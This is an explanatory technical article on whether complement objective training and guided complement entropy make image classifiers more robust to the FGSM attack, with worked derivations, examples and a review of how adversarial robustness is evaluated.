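# Does training that suppresses wrong-class confidence improve robustness to single-step adversarial attacks?

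## What does the question ask, and what background does it need?

Complement objective training (COT) trains neural networks to sort inputs, usually images, into classes. Ordinary training raises the probability that a network gives to the correct class. COT adds a second kind of update that evens out the probabilities of the wrong classes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Complement Objective Training*, mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary images. They also reported that it made networks more robust to single-step adversarial attacks. Under one such attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one network's error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, fell from 62.23% to 52.72%.

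A network that is wrong half the time still performs poorly, but the result is interesting because COT never shows the network an attacked image. The standard defence, adversarial training, generates new attacks throughout training. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* that this takes 10 to 100 times as much computation as normal training when the attacks are strong. COT took about 1.6 times as long as normal training, so the gain, if real, needs relatively little extra computation. However, FGSM is a weak attack, and a network can do well against it through gradient masking, where the gradients become useless to the attacker but images that fool the network still exist close to the original.

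### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A classifier with $K$ classes ends in $K$ scores called logits, one score $z_j$ for each class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose we give a four-class network a photograph of a horse, and it outputs logits of 3 for horse, 2 for dog, 0 for cat and 0 for ship. The exponentials of these logits are 20.1, 7.4, 1 and 1, which add up to 29.5. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of roughly 0.68, 0.25, 0.03 and 0.03.

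Training needs a single number, called the loss, for how bad that answer is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for one image is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the correct class $y$. Here it is $-\ln 0.68 = 0.39$. The loss would be 0.01 if the network had given the horse 0.99, and 2.30 if it had given the horse 0.10.

Only the correct class's probability appears in that formula, so swapping the dog's 0.25 with the cat's 0.03 leaves the loss at 0.38. Cross-entropy shrinks the wrong-class probabilities only indirectly, because all the probabilities must sum to 1. Chen and colleagues built COT on this observation. The network's prediction, however, depends on which logit is largest. Horse's logit is 1 higher than dog's, and an attacker has to eliminate that lead.

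### Adversarial examples and the one-step attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Most papers on the subject let the attacker change each pixel value by at most a fixed amount ε, called the perturbation budget. The permitted inputs then fill a box around the original image $x$, called an $\ell_\infty$ ball. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this a highly limited model of real attackers, but they think a classifier that fails inside the box will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks.

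How much an attack budget ε lets a pixel change depends on the pixel scale. An ε of 0.1 allows a shift of 25.5 steps out of 255 if pixels run from 0 to 1, but only half that if they run from −1 to 1. Chen and colleagues give 0.1 as the limit in their FGSM test but don't say which scale they use.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed FGSM:

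$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. FGSM uses only the signs of these rates and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. This requires one backward pass through the network.

If the loss were linear in $x$, with gradient $g$, a perturbation $\delta$ would change it by $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. When each $|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$, setting $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$ maximizes every term and raises the loss by $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. A single step would therefore find a worst-case perturbation exactly.

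The same sum explains how invisible changes do so much damage. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Say the horse's lead over the dog changes at an average rate of 0.02 per unit of pixel value, on a 0-to-1 scale. Shifting every value by 8/255 in the worst direction then moves the lead by about 1.9, when the attacker needed only 1. Shafahi and colleagues turn this around and ask for the smallest budget that would flip the answer from $y$ to another class $j$, if the logits were linear:

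$$\varepsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j \rVert_1}$$

For the horse, that is 1/61.4, or about 4/255. A training method that halved every logit would halve both the lead and the gradients, so the attacker would need the same budget as before.

Real networks are not linear. FGSM still finds the worst point in the box for two-class logistic regression, because the model's loss always rises as a single linear score falls. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to raise such a model's error at telling handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, with ε = 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale. With three or more classes, a single perturbation usually cannot align with every class's weights at once. In a deep network, the gradient also changes between the image and its perturbed version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight line from an image to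 its FGSM version and found that it crossed many separate linear pieces of the network, more than lines in random directions tend to cross.

The linear formula's accuracy varies a lot. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, Shafahi and colleagues used the formula to predict that 54.97% of images would survive an attack, and 56.22% did. For a network trained the same way on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, they predicted 56.73%, and 95.25% survived.

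### Taking many steps

The obvious repair is to take a small step, recompute the gradient and go again. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method (BIM):

$$x^{0} = x, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any value outside the box back to its edge. With ε = 8 on a 0-to-255 scale, a pixel that began at 100 must stay between 92 and 108. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and, for ε = 8, ten steps.

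They compared the two attacks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but accuracy then stayed about level until ε reached 32 out of 255. BIM was more effective at budgets below 48.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is almost the same procedure, but it starts from a random point inside the box. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which introduced PGD, restarted it 100,000 times on each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. The paper conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though it did not rule out isolated points with far higher loss. Carlini and colleagues see little use in running both BIM and PGD as two separate tests, since they differ only in where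 they start. A third related attack, the momentum iterative method (MIM), carries earlier gradients over into each new step.

### What the attacker knows

A robustness figure also needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Without all of these details, nobody can test the claim. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) gives an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy, for $\ell_\infty$ changes up to ε = 0.031, when the attacker has full white-box access.

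An attacker with white-box access has the target network's parameters and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on a different network and then tries them on the target. This often works because separately trained networks make many of the same mistakes. Transfer attacks are also a useful check on a target with misleading gradients, since they don't use those gradients.

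But a transfer attack can fail simply because the two networks are too different. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes a defended model that lost almost no accuracy under transfer attacks but had a true robust accuracy of 0%.

### Why a failed attack proves little

For a classifier $f$, the quantity everyone would like to know is the true robust accuracy:

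$$A(\varepsilon) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') \neq y\big]\Big]$$

An image counts towards $A$ only if the network labels every point in its box correctly. An attack tries only one or a few of these points, so it can miss a misclassified point elsewhere in the box. Accuracy under a named attack, which papers report as robust accuracy, is therefore an upper bound on $A$.

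The bound can be very loose. Uesato and colleagues re-attacked several published defences without relying on the models' own gradients. Accuracy under attack fell from 75% to under 10% for PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence, at ε = 8/255, and from 75% to 0% for an ImageNet defence based on removing noise, at ε = 2/255. Loose bounds also make comparisons between models unreliable. If one network scores 47% under FGSM and another scores 38%, both could have a true robust accuracy of zero, or the second could be more robust than the first.

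It is tempting to blame all this on attackers who don't search hard enough, but an attack can maximise its loss perfectly and still miss. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a toy network with two inputs, three classes and no hidden layers. Its logits are

$$z_0 = 0.2x_0 + 0.8x_1,\quad z_1 = 0.9x_0 + 0.4x_1,\quad z_2 = 0.3x_0 + 0.9x_1.$$

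An input of class 0 is at (−0.55, 0.50), and an attack can change each coordinate by at most ε = 0.1. FGSM moves the input to (−0.45, 0.40), which has the highest cross-entropy in the allowed box, 0.962. The network still classifies that point as class 0, with a score of 0.230 against 0.225 for the next-highest class. The point (−0.45, 0.60) has a lower cross-entropy, 0.951, but the network classifies it as class 2.

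Cross-entropy depends on the total probability of the wrong classes, not on how that probability is divided among them. The FGSM step raised class 1, which was far from being the predicted class, and left class 2 unchanged, though it needed only 0.005 more to become the prediction. This is a reason for some caution about using FGSM to judge a method whose purpose is to rearrange the wrong classes.

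Researchers can't simply compute $A$ for a large network, because finding the worst perturbation exactly is NP-hard (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022, *Make Some Noise*). Instead, they tighten the bound by using stronger and more varied attacks. Carlini and colleagues write that FGSM was "never intended to be a strong attack" for this purpose and should never be the only attack used.

AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), is now a common choice. It runs four different attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses it. Even so, the result is an upper bound on robustness. A lower bound requires a proof that the box contains no adversarial example.

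### Three meanings of "suppressing wrong-class confidence"

"Suppressing wrong-class confidence" can mean lowering the total probability of the wrong classes, spreading that probability more evenly across them, or lowering the model's confidence overall. The first and third conflict when the model classifies an input correctly, because lowering the total wrong-class probability raises the probability of the correct class, while lowering overall confidence reduces it. The "lead" is the correct class's logit minus the largest wrong-class logit.

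| Change | Horse | Dog | Cat | Ship | Cross-entropy | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Lower the wrong-class total | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 2.42 |
| Flatten across wrong classes | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1.86 |
| Lower overall confidence (halve all logits) | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

Plain cross-entropy training lowers the total probability assigned to the wrong classes. Complement objective training (COT) also spreads that probability more evenly among them. It alternates cross-entropy updates with updates that raise complement entropy, the entropy of the wrong-class probabilities after rescaling them to sum to one. Its stated aim is a network that is *more* confident in the correct class. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy* (Chen, Liang and colleagues,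 2019) seeks both to lower the wrong-class total and to flatten it with a single loss, guided complement entropy (GCE), which multiplies complement entropy by a power of the correct-class probability. The incentive to flatten therefore grows as the correct-class probability rises.

Other methods lower confidence overall:

- Label smoothing changes the training targets. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the correct class gets a target of 0.91 and each wrong class 0.01.
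- Logit squeezing, which Kannan and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, introduced, adds a penalty on the size of the logits.
- The confidence penalty of Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, rewards entropy over all the classes, including the correct one.

In the table, lowering confidence raises the wrong-class total from 0.32 to 0.51, so it hardly counts as suppressing the wrong classes. Label smoothing is a mixed case because its targets are equal across the wrong classes, as in COT, but also cap the correct class's probability. A robustness result for one of these methods is weak evidence about the others.

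Flattening the wrong-class probabilities also discards information. Pereyra and colleagues observe that these probabilities reflect how a network generalises, and that a network shown a BMW is clearly better if it gives "Audi" a probability of $10^{-3}$ and "carrot" $10^{-9}$ than the reverse. Complement entropy is highest when Audi and carrot have equal probabilities.

Learning from complementary labels is a separate subject, despite the similar name. *Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) uses "complementary label" to mean a label that names a class the input does *not* belong to, which is easier to collect than the correct label. Later work, such as *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (2023), allows several excluded classes per example. The difficulty is missing information about the correct class, whereas COT and GCE start from ordinary, fully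 labelled data.

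## What do complement objectives reward, and what gradients do they produce?

Complement entropy measures how evenly a network divides its leftover probability among the wrong classes. For an image with correct class $g$, it is the $H(q)$ in

$$q_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_g}\quad (j\neq g), \qquad H(q) = -\sum_{j\neq g} q_j\ln q_j$$

Each $q_j$ is the probability of class $j$ given that the answer is not $g$. With $K$ classes, $H$ ranges from 0, when all the leftover probability is on one wrong class, to $\ln(K-1)$, when it is spread equally over the wrong classes.

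Suppose a network gives the horse photograph probabilities of 0.70 for horse, 0.20 for dog, 0.05 for cat and 0.05 for ship. Dividing the last three by their sum, 0.30, gives $q \approx (0.667, 0.167, 0.167)$. The complement entropy is about 0.868; the maximum is $\ln 3 \approx 1.099$.

### Why the correct logit drops out

Writing each $p_j$ as a softmax shows what $H$ depends on. The shared denominator cancels, and so does the correct class's own term:

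$$q_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k\neq g} e^{z_k}}$$

This is a softmax over the wrong logits alone. If the three wrong logits stay fixed, $H$ is 0.868 whether the horse has a probability of 0.01 or 0.99. The derivative of $H$ with respect to $z_g$ is therefore exactly zero, and complement entropy on its own neither raises nor lowers the correct logit. (A training step changes weights that all the logits share, so the horse's logit may still drift as a side effect.)

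For the wrong logits, the softmax derivative is $\partial q_k/\partial z_j = q_k(\mathbf{1}[k=j] - q_j)$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_j} = -\sum_{k\neq g}(\ln q_k + 1)\,q_k\,(\mathbf{1}[k=j]-q_j) = -q_j\,(\ln q_j + H)$$

The derivative changes sign at $q_j = e^{-H}$, which is 0.42 in the example. Raising the entropy lowers the logit of any wrong class whose $q_j$ is above that level and raises the rest. In the example, the derivative is −0.308 for dog and +0.154 each for cat and ship. The derivatives always sum to zero, so a small step along the gradient leaves the average wrong-class logit unchanged.

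The complement gradient doesn't shrink as the network becomes confident. Cross-entropy's derivative for a wrong logit is $p_j$, so if the horse's probability rises to 0.997 and the other classes keep their proportions, the dog's derivative falls from 0.20 to 0.002. The complement derivative stays at 0.308 in magnitude. But it almost vanishes when one wrong class holds nearly all the leftover probability. If dog held 99.8% of it, dog's complement derivative would be only −0.014, so the objective flattens a moderately uneven distribution much faster than an extremely uneven one.

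### COT's two alternating updates

COT makes a cross-entropy update and then a complement update on each batch of images. The complement update needs its own forward and backward pass, which is why training takes 1.6 times as long.

Chen and colleagues divide complement entropy by $K-1$ in all their experiments. They found that this balanced the two objectives well enough that they didn't need to adjust the learning rates. The division also makes the complement objective very small on tasks with many classes. Its largest possible value is $(\ln 9)/9 \approx 0.24$ with ten classes and $(\ln 999)/999 \approx 0.007$ with a thousand.

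On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, COT lowered the error of all five networks tried. ResNet-110's error fell from 7.56% to an average of 6.99% over five runs, but WideResNet-28-10's fell only from 4.40% to 4.34%. The error of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet fell from 24.7% to 24.4%, and that of a speech-command classifier from 6.06% to 4.50%.

### GCE's single loss

In the later GCE paper, Chen and colleagues attribute most of COT's robustness to the flattening of the wrong classes. They suspected that COT's two gradients compete, and designed one loss to do both jobs:

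$$L_{\mathrm{GCE}} = -\,p_g^{\alpha}\,\frac{H(q)}{\ln(K-1)}$$

Training minimises this, averaged over the batch. The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which would reward *uneven* probabilities across the wrong classes, but the surrounding text and plots make the intended sign clear. Dividing by $\ln(K-1)$ keeps the loss between −1 and 0 for any number of classes, so the same learning schedule can work for different datasets. There must be at least three classes, because with two there is only one wrong class and so no distribution to even out.

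The guiding factor, $p_g^\alpha$, weakens the flattening on images the network still gets badly wrong. For the horse at α = 1/3, the factor is $0.70^{1/3} \approx 0.888$ and the normalised entropy is 0.790, so the loss is about −0.70.

Unlike complement entropy, GCE does have a gradient for the correct logit. Writing $h$ for the normalised entropy $H/\ln(K-1)$, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_g} = -\alpha\,p_g^{\alpha}(1-p_g)\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_g^{\alpha}\left[\alpha\,p_j\,h + \frac{q_j(\ln q_j + H)}{\ln(K-1)}\right]$$

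The table shows how each objective moves the logits in the horse example, per unit of step size. The COT row sums COT's two updates as if both started from the same weights.

| Objective | Horse | Dog | Cat | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +0.300 | −0.200 | −0.050 | −0.050 |
| Complement entropy ÷ 3 | 0 | −0.103 | +0.051 | +0.051 |
| COT, both updates | +0.300 | −0.303 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
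| GCE, α = 1/3 | +0.070 | −0.296 | +0.113 | +0.113 |

COT and GCE both lower the dog's logit about 50% faster than cross-entropy does. But GCE raises the horse's logit less than a quarter as fast, and most of its gradient goes toward evening out the probabilities of the wrong classes.

The COT rows also bear on the suspicion that its gradients compete. They do pull in opposite directions on cat and ship, where they nearly cancel. They agree on the dog, though, which is the class that threatens the prediction. In fact, the two directions can never conflict overall for a single image, if we treat the logits as free variables. Their dot product is

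$$(1-p_g)\sum_{j\neq g} q_j\cdot q_j(\ln q_j + H)$$

The sum is the covariance, under $q$, between $q_j$ and $\ln q_j$. It can't be negative, because $\ln q_j$ increases with $q_j$. Any competition would have to arise in the shared weights or between different images in a batch. The GCE paper presents the idea of competition only as a conjecture.

### The flat valley and the choice of α

Chen and colleagues plot the losses for a three-class problem to show why complement entropy needs a guiding factor. Class 0 is correct and the axes are the probabilities of the two wrong classes, so the ideal prediction is at the origin.

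Plain complement entropy, with its sign reversed to make it a loss, is lowest wherever the two wrong probabilities are equal. These minima form a flat valley running out from the origin, where both wrong probabilities are zero. The predictions (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.02, 0.49, 0.49) both have a loss of −0.693, although the second gives the correct class a probability of only 0.02. A network trained on this loss alone could settle anywhere in the valley. COT avoids this problem because its cross-entropy updates push the wrong probabilities towards zero.

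GCE tilts the valley floor. The loss along it is $-p_0^\alpha$, which falls to −1 at the ideal answer, and α controls where most of the fall happens. Class 0 becomes the prediction once its probability passes one third, where the loss is −0.33 for α = 1, −0.69 for α = 1/3 and −0.90 for α = 1/10. With a very small α, then, most of the fall happens before the network gets the answer right, and little slope remains. At α = 0 the floor is flat again. Chen and colleagues conclude that α should be neither too close to 1 nor too small.

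Their accuracy figures on unattacked images clearly support the upper limit on α. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, error was 40.59% with α = 1/2, compared with 31.9% for cross-entropy and 31.75% for α = 1/3. On CIFAR-10 the errors were 9.18%, 7.99% and 7.18%, in the same order. The lower limit is harder to determine, because the smallest value they tried, 1/5, had the lowest error on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs. They nevertheless used 1/3 for the attack experiments.

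Small initial gradients may explain part of the trouble with α = 1/2. An untrained network on CIFAR-100 gives each class a probability of about 0.01. The initial upward push on the correct logit is 0.99 under cross-entropy, 0.071 under GCE with α = 1/3, and 0.050 under GCE with α = 1/2. But with ten classes, the initial push is about 0.14 for either α, so a slow start can't fully explain the poor CIFAR-10 result.

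### Does a larger lead mean a more distant boundary?

The argument for robustness concerns the strongest wrong class. In the COT paper, Chen and colleagues show a photograph of a horse to which a cross-entropy network also assigns noticeable probability of being an "airplane" or "automobile", while the COT network does not. They conjecture that flattening the wrong-class probabilities helps because it makes any wrong class unlikely to be strong enough to "challenge" the correct one. They use this mainly to explain better accuracy on new images.

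The GCE paper takes the idea further. It connects the gap between the correct class and its rivals to the minimum adversarial distortion, the smallest change to an image that alters the prediction. The supporting theorem comes from Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which introduced CLEVER, a score that estimates robustness from sampled gradients. For changes limited pixel by pixel, the theorem guarantees that the prediction survives any perturbation with

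$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \min_{j\neq g}\frac{z_g - z_j}{L_j}$$

Here $L_j$ is the Lipschitz constant of the lead over class $j$, the fastest rate at which that lead can change. It equals the largest sum of absolute pixel gradients of the lead anywhere in the region considered. The expression resembles the linear estimate of Shafahi and colleagues, but it gives a guarantee because it uses the steepest gradient in the region rather than the gradient at the image.

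COT and GCE act on the numerator. In the running example, the horse leads the dog by $\ln(0.70/0.20) = 1.25$. Flattening the wrong classes to 0.10 each, with the horse still at 0.70, increases that lead to 1.95. If $L_j$ for the dog stays at 61.4, the guaranteed distance to a dog prediction grows from 5.2/255 to 8.1/255. If flattening also increases the steepness $L_j$ by 55%, the guaranteed distance stays at 5.2/255. Both methods' losses depend only on the network's outputs at the training images, so they can affect $L_j$ only indirectly.

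The theorem also takes the minimum over all the wrong classes, not just the closest one. Flattening lowers the probability of dog but raises that of ship, whose distance behind horse shrinks from 2.64 to 1.95. Suppose the network is steeper in the ship's direction, with $L_j = 120$. Flattening then raises the guaranteed distance for dog from 5.2/255 to 8.1/255 but lowers the one for ship from 5.6/255 to 4.1/255. The prediction's overall guarantee therefore falls from 5.2/255 to 4.1/255, even though its closest rival by probability is weaker.

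*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes a method that accounts for steepness explicitly, Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku and colleagues introduced in 2018. For changes measured by Euclidean length, the paper gives the matching guaranteed distance as the lead divided by the product of $\sqrt{2}$ and the network's Lipschitz constant. To secure a chosen distance $c$, the method adds $\sqrt{2}\,c$ times that constant to every wrong logit during training. A steeper network therefore needs a proportionally larger lead, so scaling up all its logits brings it no closer to the target.

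All these guarantees are lower bounds, and a network may be much safer than its bound suggests. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested whether the lead tracks the true distance in practice, using adversarially trained CIFAR models. They estimated the distance from each of 10,000 test images to the nearest decision boundary with an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, then compared how the distances and the leads ranked the images. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, was between 0.68 and 0.85 for nearly all the models, but only 0.28 and 0.43 for two trained with methods that try to maximise the input distance directly.

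This is some evidence that the lead is informative, but it doesn't carry over well to COT or GCE. The correlation compares images *within* a model. Doubling every logit would leave it unchanged, so it can't show that a model with larger leads is more robust than another. One network with a correlation of 0.83 had a robust accuracy of just 18.95%. Ngnawé and colleagues also studied only models trained on attacked images, and they caution that these distances may mean little for fragile models, where every image is close to a boundary.

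### What the cluster plots can show

The second argument for robustness rests on plots of the models' internal representations of CIFAR-10 images. Both papers make these plots with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Chen and colleagues describe COT's clusters as "narrower" than those from cross-entropy, with clean boundaries, and expect this to make classification more robust. The GCE plots also show less overlap between classes.

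t-SNE is a poor tool for judging how narrow a cluster is. It converts the distances from each point into a set of neighbour probabilities, using a length scale that it chooses separately for each point, and then arranges the points on the page to reproduce those probabilities as well as it can. Much of the information about absolute distance disappears in the first step. In particular, adding the same constant to every squared distance between points doesn't change the result.

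Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this property to build impostor datasets. They measure separation with the silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, and has a maximum of 1. They prove that for any clustered dataset, another exists with exactly the same possible t-SNE plots and an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's silhouette score, so even a perfectly clustered plot can come from data with almost no separation.

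The proof leaves open whether the COT and GCE plots are misleading. The impostors may need almost as many dimensions as there are points, far more than the last layers of a CIFAR-10 network have when the plot covers thousands of images. They also preserve the order of the distances, so a plot can still give some idea of which images are neighbours. Earlier theory shows that sufficiently well-separated clusters produce well-separated plots, but the strength of the separation can't be inferred from the plot's appearance. The silhouette score, or a ratio of distances within and between classes, would have tested the claim directly on the original representations.

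Even if the clusters are tighter, they are clusters of representations, whereas an attacker changes pixels. A network's final layer is linear, so the distance from a representation to the boundary between two classes is the difference between their logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. But the earlier layers determine how far a small change in the pixels can move the representation.

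In ordinary networks it can move a long way. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained two types of network on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, well past perfect training accuracy. By then the representations of the training images had undergone neural collapse, forming clusters that would look nearly ideal in a t-SNE plot. Each class had shrunk almost to a point, and the ten class centres were about 96 degrees apart, as far apart in angle as ten directions can be.

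Su and colleagues then attacked the training images with ten gradient steps at ε = 8/255. The perturbed representations left their own clusters and landed at a small angle from the centre of a wrong class. An attack that aimed each class at the next one in the list succeeded on every image. Random noise of similar size barely disturbed the clusters, so their tightness did reflect stability to random noise, but not to adversarial attacks.

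Tight clusters are not necessary for robustness either. Adversarially trained networks also developed them, and their clusters held together under attack. But Su and colleagues also trained networks with TRADES, a defence that penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images. Those networks were robust, although their measures of collapse were about ten times further from the ideal than under adversarial training. None of the networks used COT or GCE, and Su and colleagues measured collapse on training images, whereas the COT plot shows test images. The experiment therefore doesn't show how robust COT and GCE networks are, but it does show that their clusters are not a reason to expect robustness.

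## Why can a one-step attack fail on a model that is not robust?

FGSM computes one gradient and takes a single step of the maximum allowed size, using only the gradient's signs. It can miss a nearby adversarial example if the gradient points away from the nearest boundary, which can happen when training flattens the wrong-class probabilities. It can also miss one if the model is so confident that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Neither problem makes the model more robust, because neither moves the boundary further from the image.

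### The attack's gradient is an average over the wrong classes

For an image of class $g$, the loss is $-\ln p_g$. Differentiating the softmax with respect to the image $x$ gives

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j} p_j\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_g = \sum_{j\neq g} p_j\,(\nabla_x z_j-\nabla_x z_g)$$

where the second step uses the fact that the probabilities sum to 1. Write $d_j = \nabla_x z_j-\nabla_x z_g$ for the direction in which class $j$ gains on the correct class, and replace $p_j$ with $(1-p_g)\,q_j$:

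$$\nabla_x L = (1-p_g)\sum_{j\neq g} q_j\,d_j$$

The weights $q_j$ are the rescaled wrong-class probabilities from the definition of complement entropy. COT and GCE train the network to make these weights equal, so both directly change the direction of the FGSM step.

In an ordinary network, one wrong class usually dominates the sum, so an untargeted attack, which specifies no target class, in effect targets the most similar class. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, Hou, Han and Li (2022) ran an untargeted 20-step PGD attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The network classified over 40% of the dog images as cats and over 40% of the cat images as dogs.

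The paper's version of the gradient leaves out $\nabla_x z_g$ on the grounds that $p_g$ is nearly 1. This isn't safe, because the correct class has a weight of $1-p_g$ in the sum, which equals the total weight of all the wrong classes, however small both are. The true gradient therefore always includes a term that lowers the correct logit as well as terms that raise the wrong ones.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, rearrange the same sum by the rank of each logit. With three wrong classes, numbered from the largest logit to the smallest, it becomes

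$$\sum_j q_j d_j = d_1 + (1-q_1)(\nabla_x z_2-\nabla_x z_1) + q_3(\nabla_x z_3-\nabla_x z_2)$$

The term $d_1$ is the direction that helps the strongest rival overtake the correct class, and the later terms interfere with it. If the strongest rival has 90% of the wrong-class probability and the other two rivals have 5% each, the interfering terms have weights of 0.10 and 0.05. If all three rivals have equal probability, the weights are 0.67 and 0.33.

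### A linear example

How much the interference matters depends on the directions $d_j$. Here is an illustration with invented numbers: a linear classifier with three inputs and three wrong classes, where

$$d_1 = (3,-1,-1),\quad d_2 = (-1,3,-1),\quad d_3 = (-1,-1,3)$$

The linear formula of Shafahi and colleagues gives the distance to each boundary as the logit gap divided by the $\ell_1$ norm of $d_j$. All three norms are 5, so if the correct logit leads every wrong class by 2, the nearest boundary is at a distance of $2/5 = 0.4$.

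In FGSM's gradient, however, the three directions have equal weights. Their average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the attack raises all three inputs. Per unit of ε, class 1 gains 3 from the first input and loses 1 from each of the others, for a net gain of 1. The other two classes gain at the same rate. FGSM therefore needs ε = 2, five times the true distance.

If classes 2 and 3 are further behind, so that the gaps are 2, 4.89 and 4.89, the nearest boundary stays where it was. But class 1 now has 90% of the wrong-class probability, so the weighted sum is (2.6, −0.8, −0.8) and FGSM raises the first input and lowers the others. This is the best possible direction, and the attack succeeds at ε = 0.4.

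| Logit gaps | Weights $q$ | FGSM direction | True distance | ε that FGSM needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (+, +, +) | 0.4 | 2 |
| 2, 4.89, 4.89 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | (+, −, −) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4, 0.98, 0.98 (row above, all logits ÷ 5) | 0.47, 0.26, 0.26 | (+, +, +) | 0.4 | 2 |

The first two models are equally far from their nearest boundary, and the one with flatter wrong classes has three boundaries at that distance instead of one. Yet an evaluator who tested both with FGSM at ε = 1 would conclude that the flatter model was robust and the other was not.

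The weights needn't be exactly equal for this to happen. In the example, FGSM raises an input whenever the matching class has more than a quarter of the wrong-class probability. With class 1 at a gap of 2, the attack misses the nearest boundary as long as the other two gaps are below about 2.69. Just above that, the signs flip and the attack finds the boundary. A small change in training could therefore produce a large change in FGSM accuracy.

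In the last row of the table, dividing every logit by 5 leaves the true distance at 0.4 because the logit gap and the gradient gap shrink by the same factor. But the division flattens $q$ enough to misdirect FGSM, so the attack's success depends on the scale of the logits even though the model's robustness does not. To improve robustness, a defence has to shrink the gradient gap *more* than the logit gap. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training on MNIST reduces both, but reduces the gradient gap much more.

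Flattening can also make a network more robust, though FGSM exaggerates the gain. A small step along the gradient of complement entropy keeps the average wrong logit fixed, as its derivatives showed. Suppose a network flattened the gaps of 2, 4.89 and 4.89 to their average, 3.93, without changing any $d_j$. The true distance would nearly double, from 0.4 to 0.79, while the ε that FGSM needs would rise almost tenfold, from 0.4 to 3.93. So showing that FGSM overstates a method's robustness doesn't show that the method has none.

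### How large is the effect likely to be?

The fivefold error in the example occurs because the directions nearly cancel, since a step that helps one wrong class hurts the others. The effect may be less extreme in an image network because every $d_j$ contains the same term, $-\nabla_x z_g$. This term lowers the correct logit, which helps all the wrong classes at once, and averaging doesn't weaken it.

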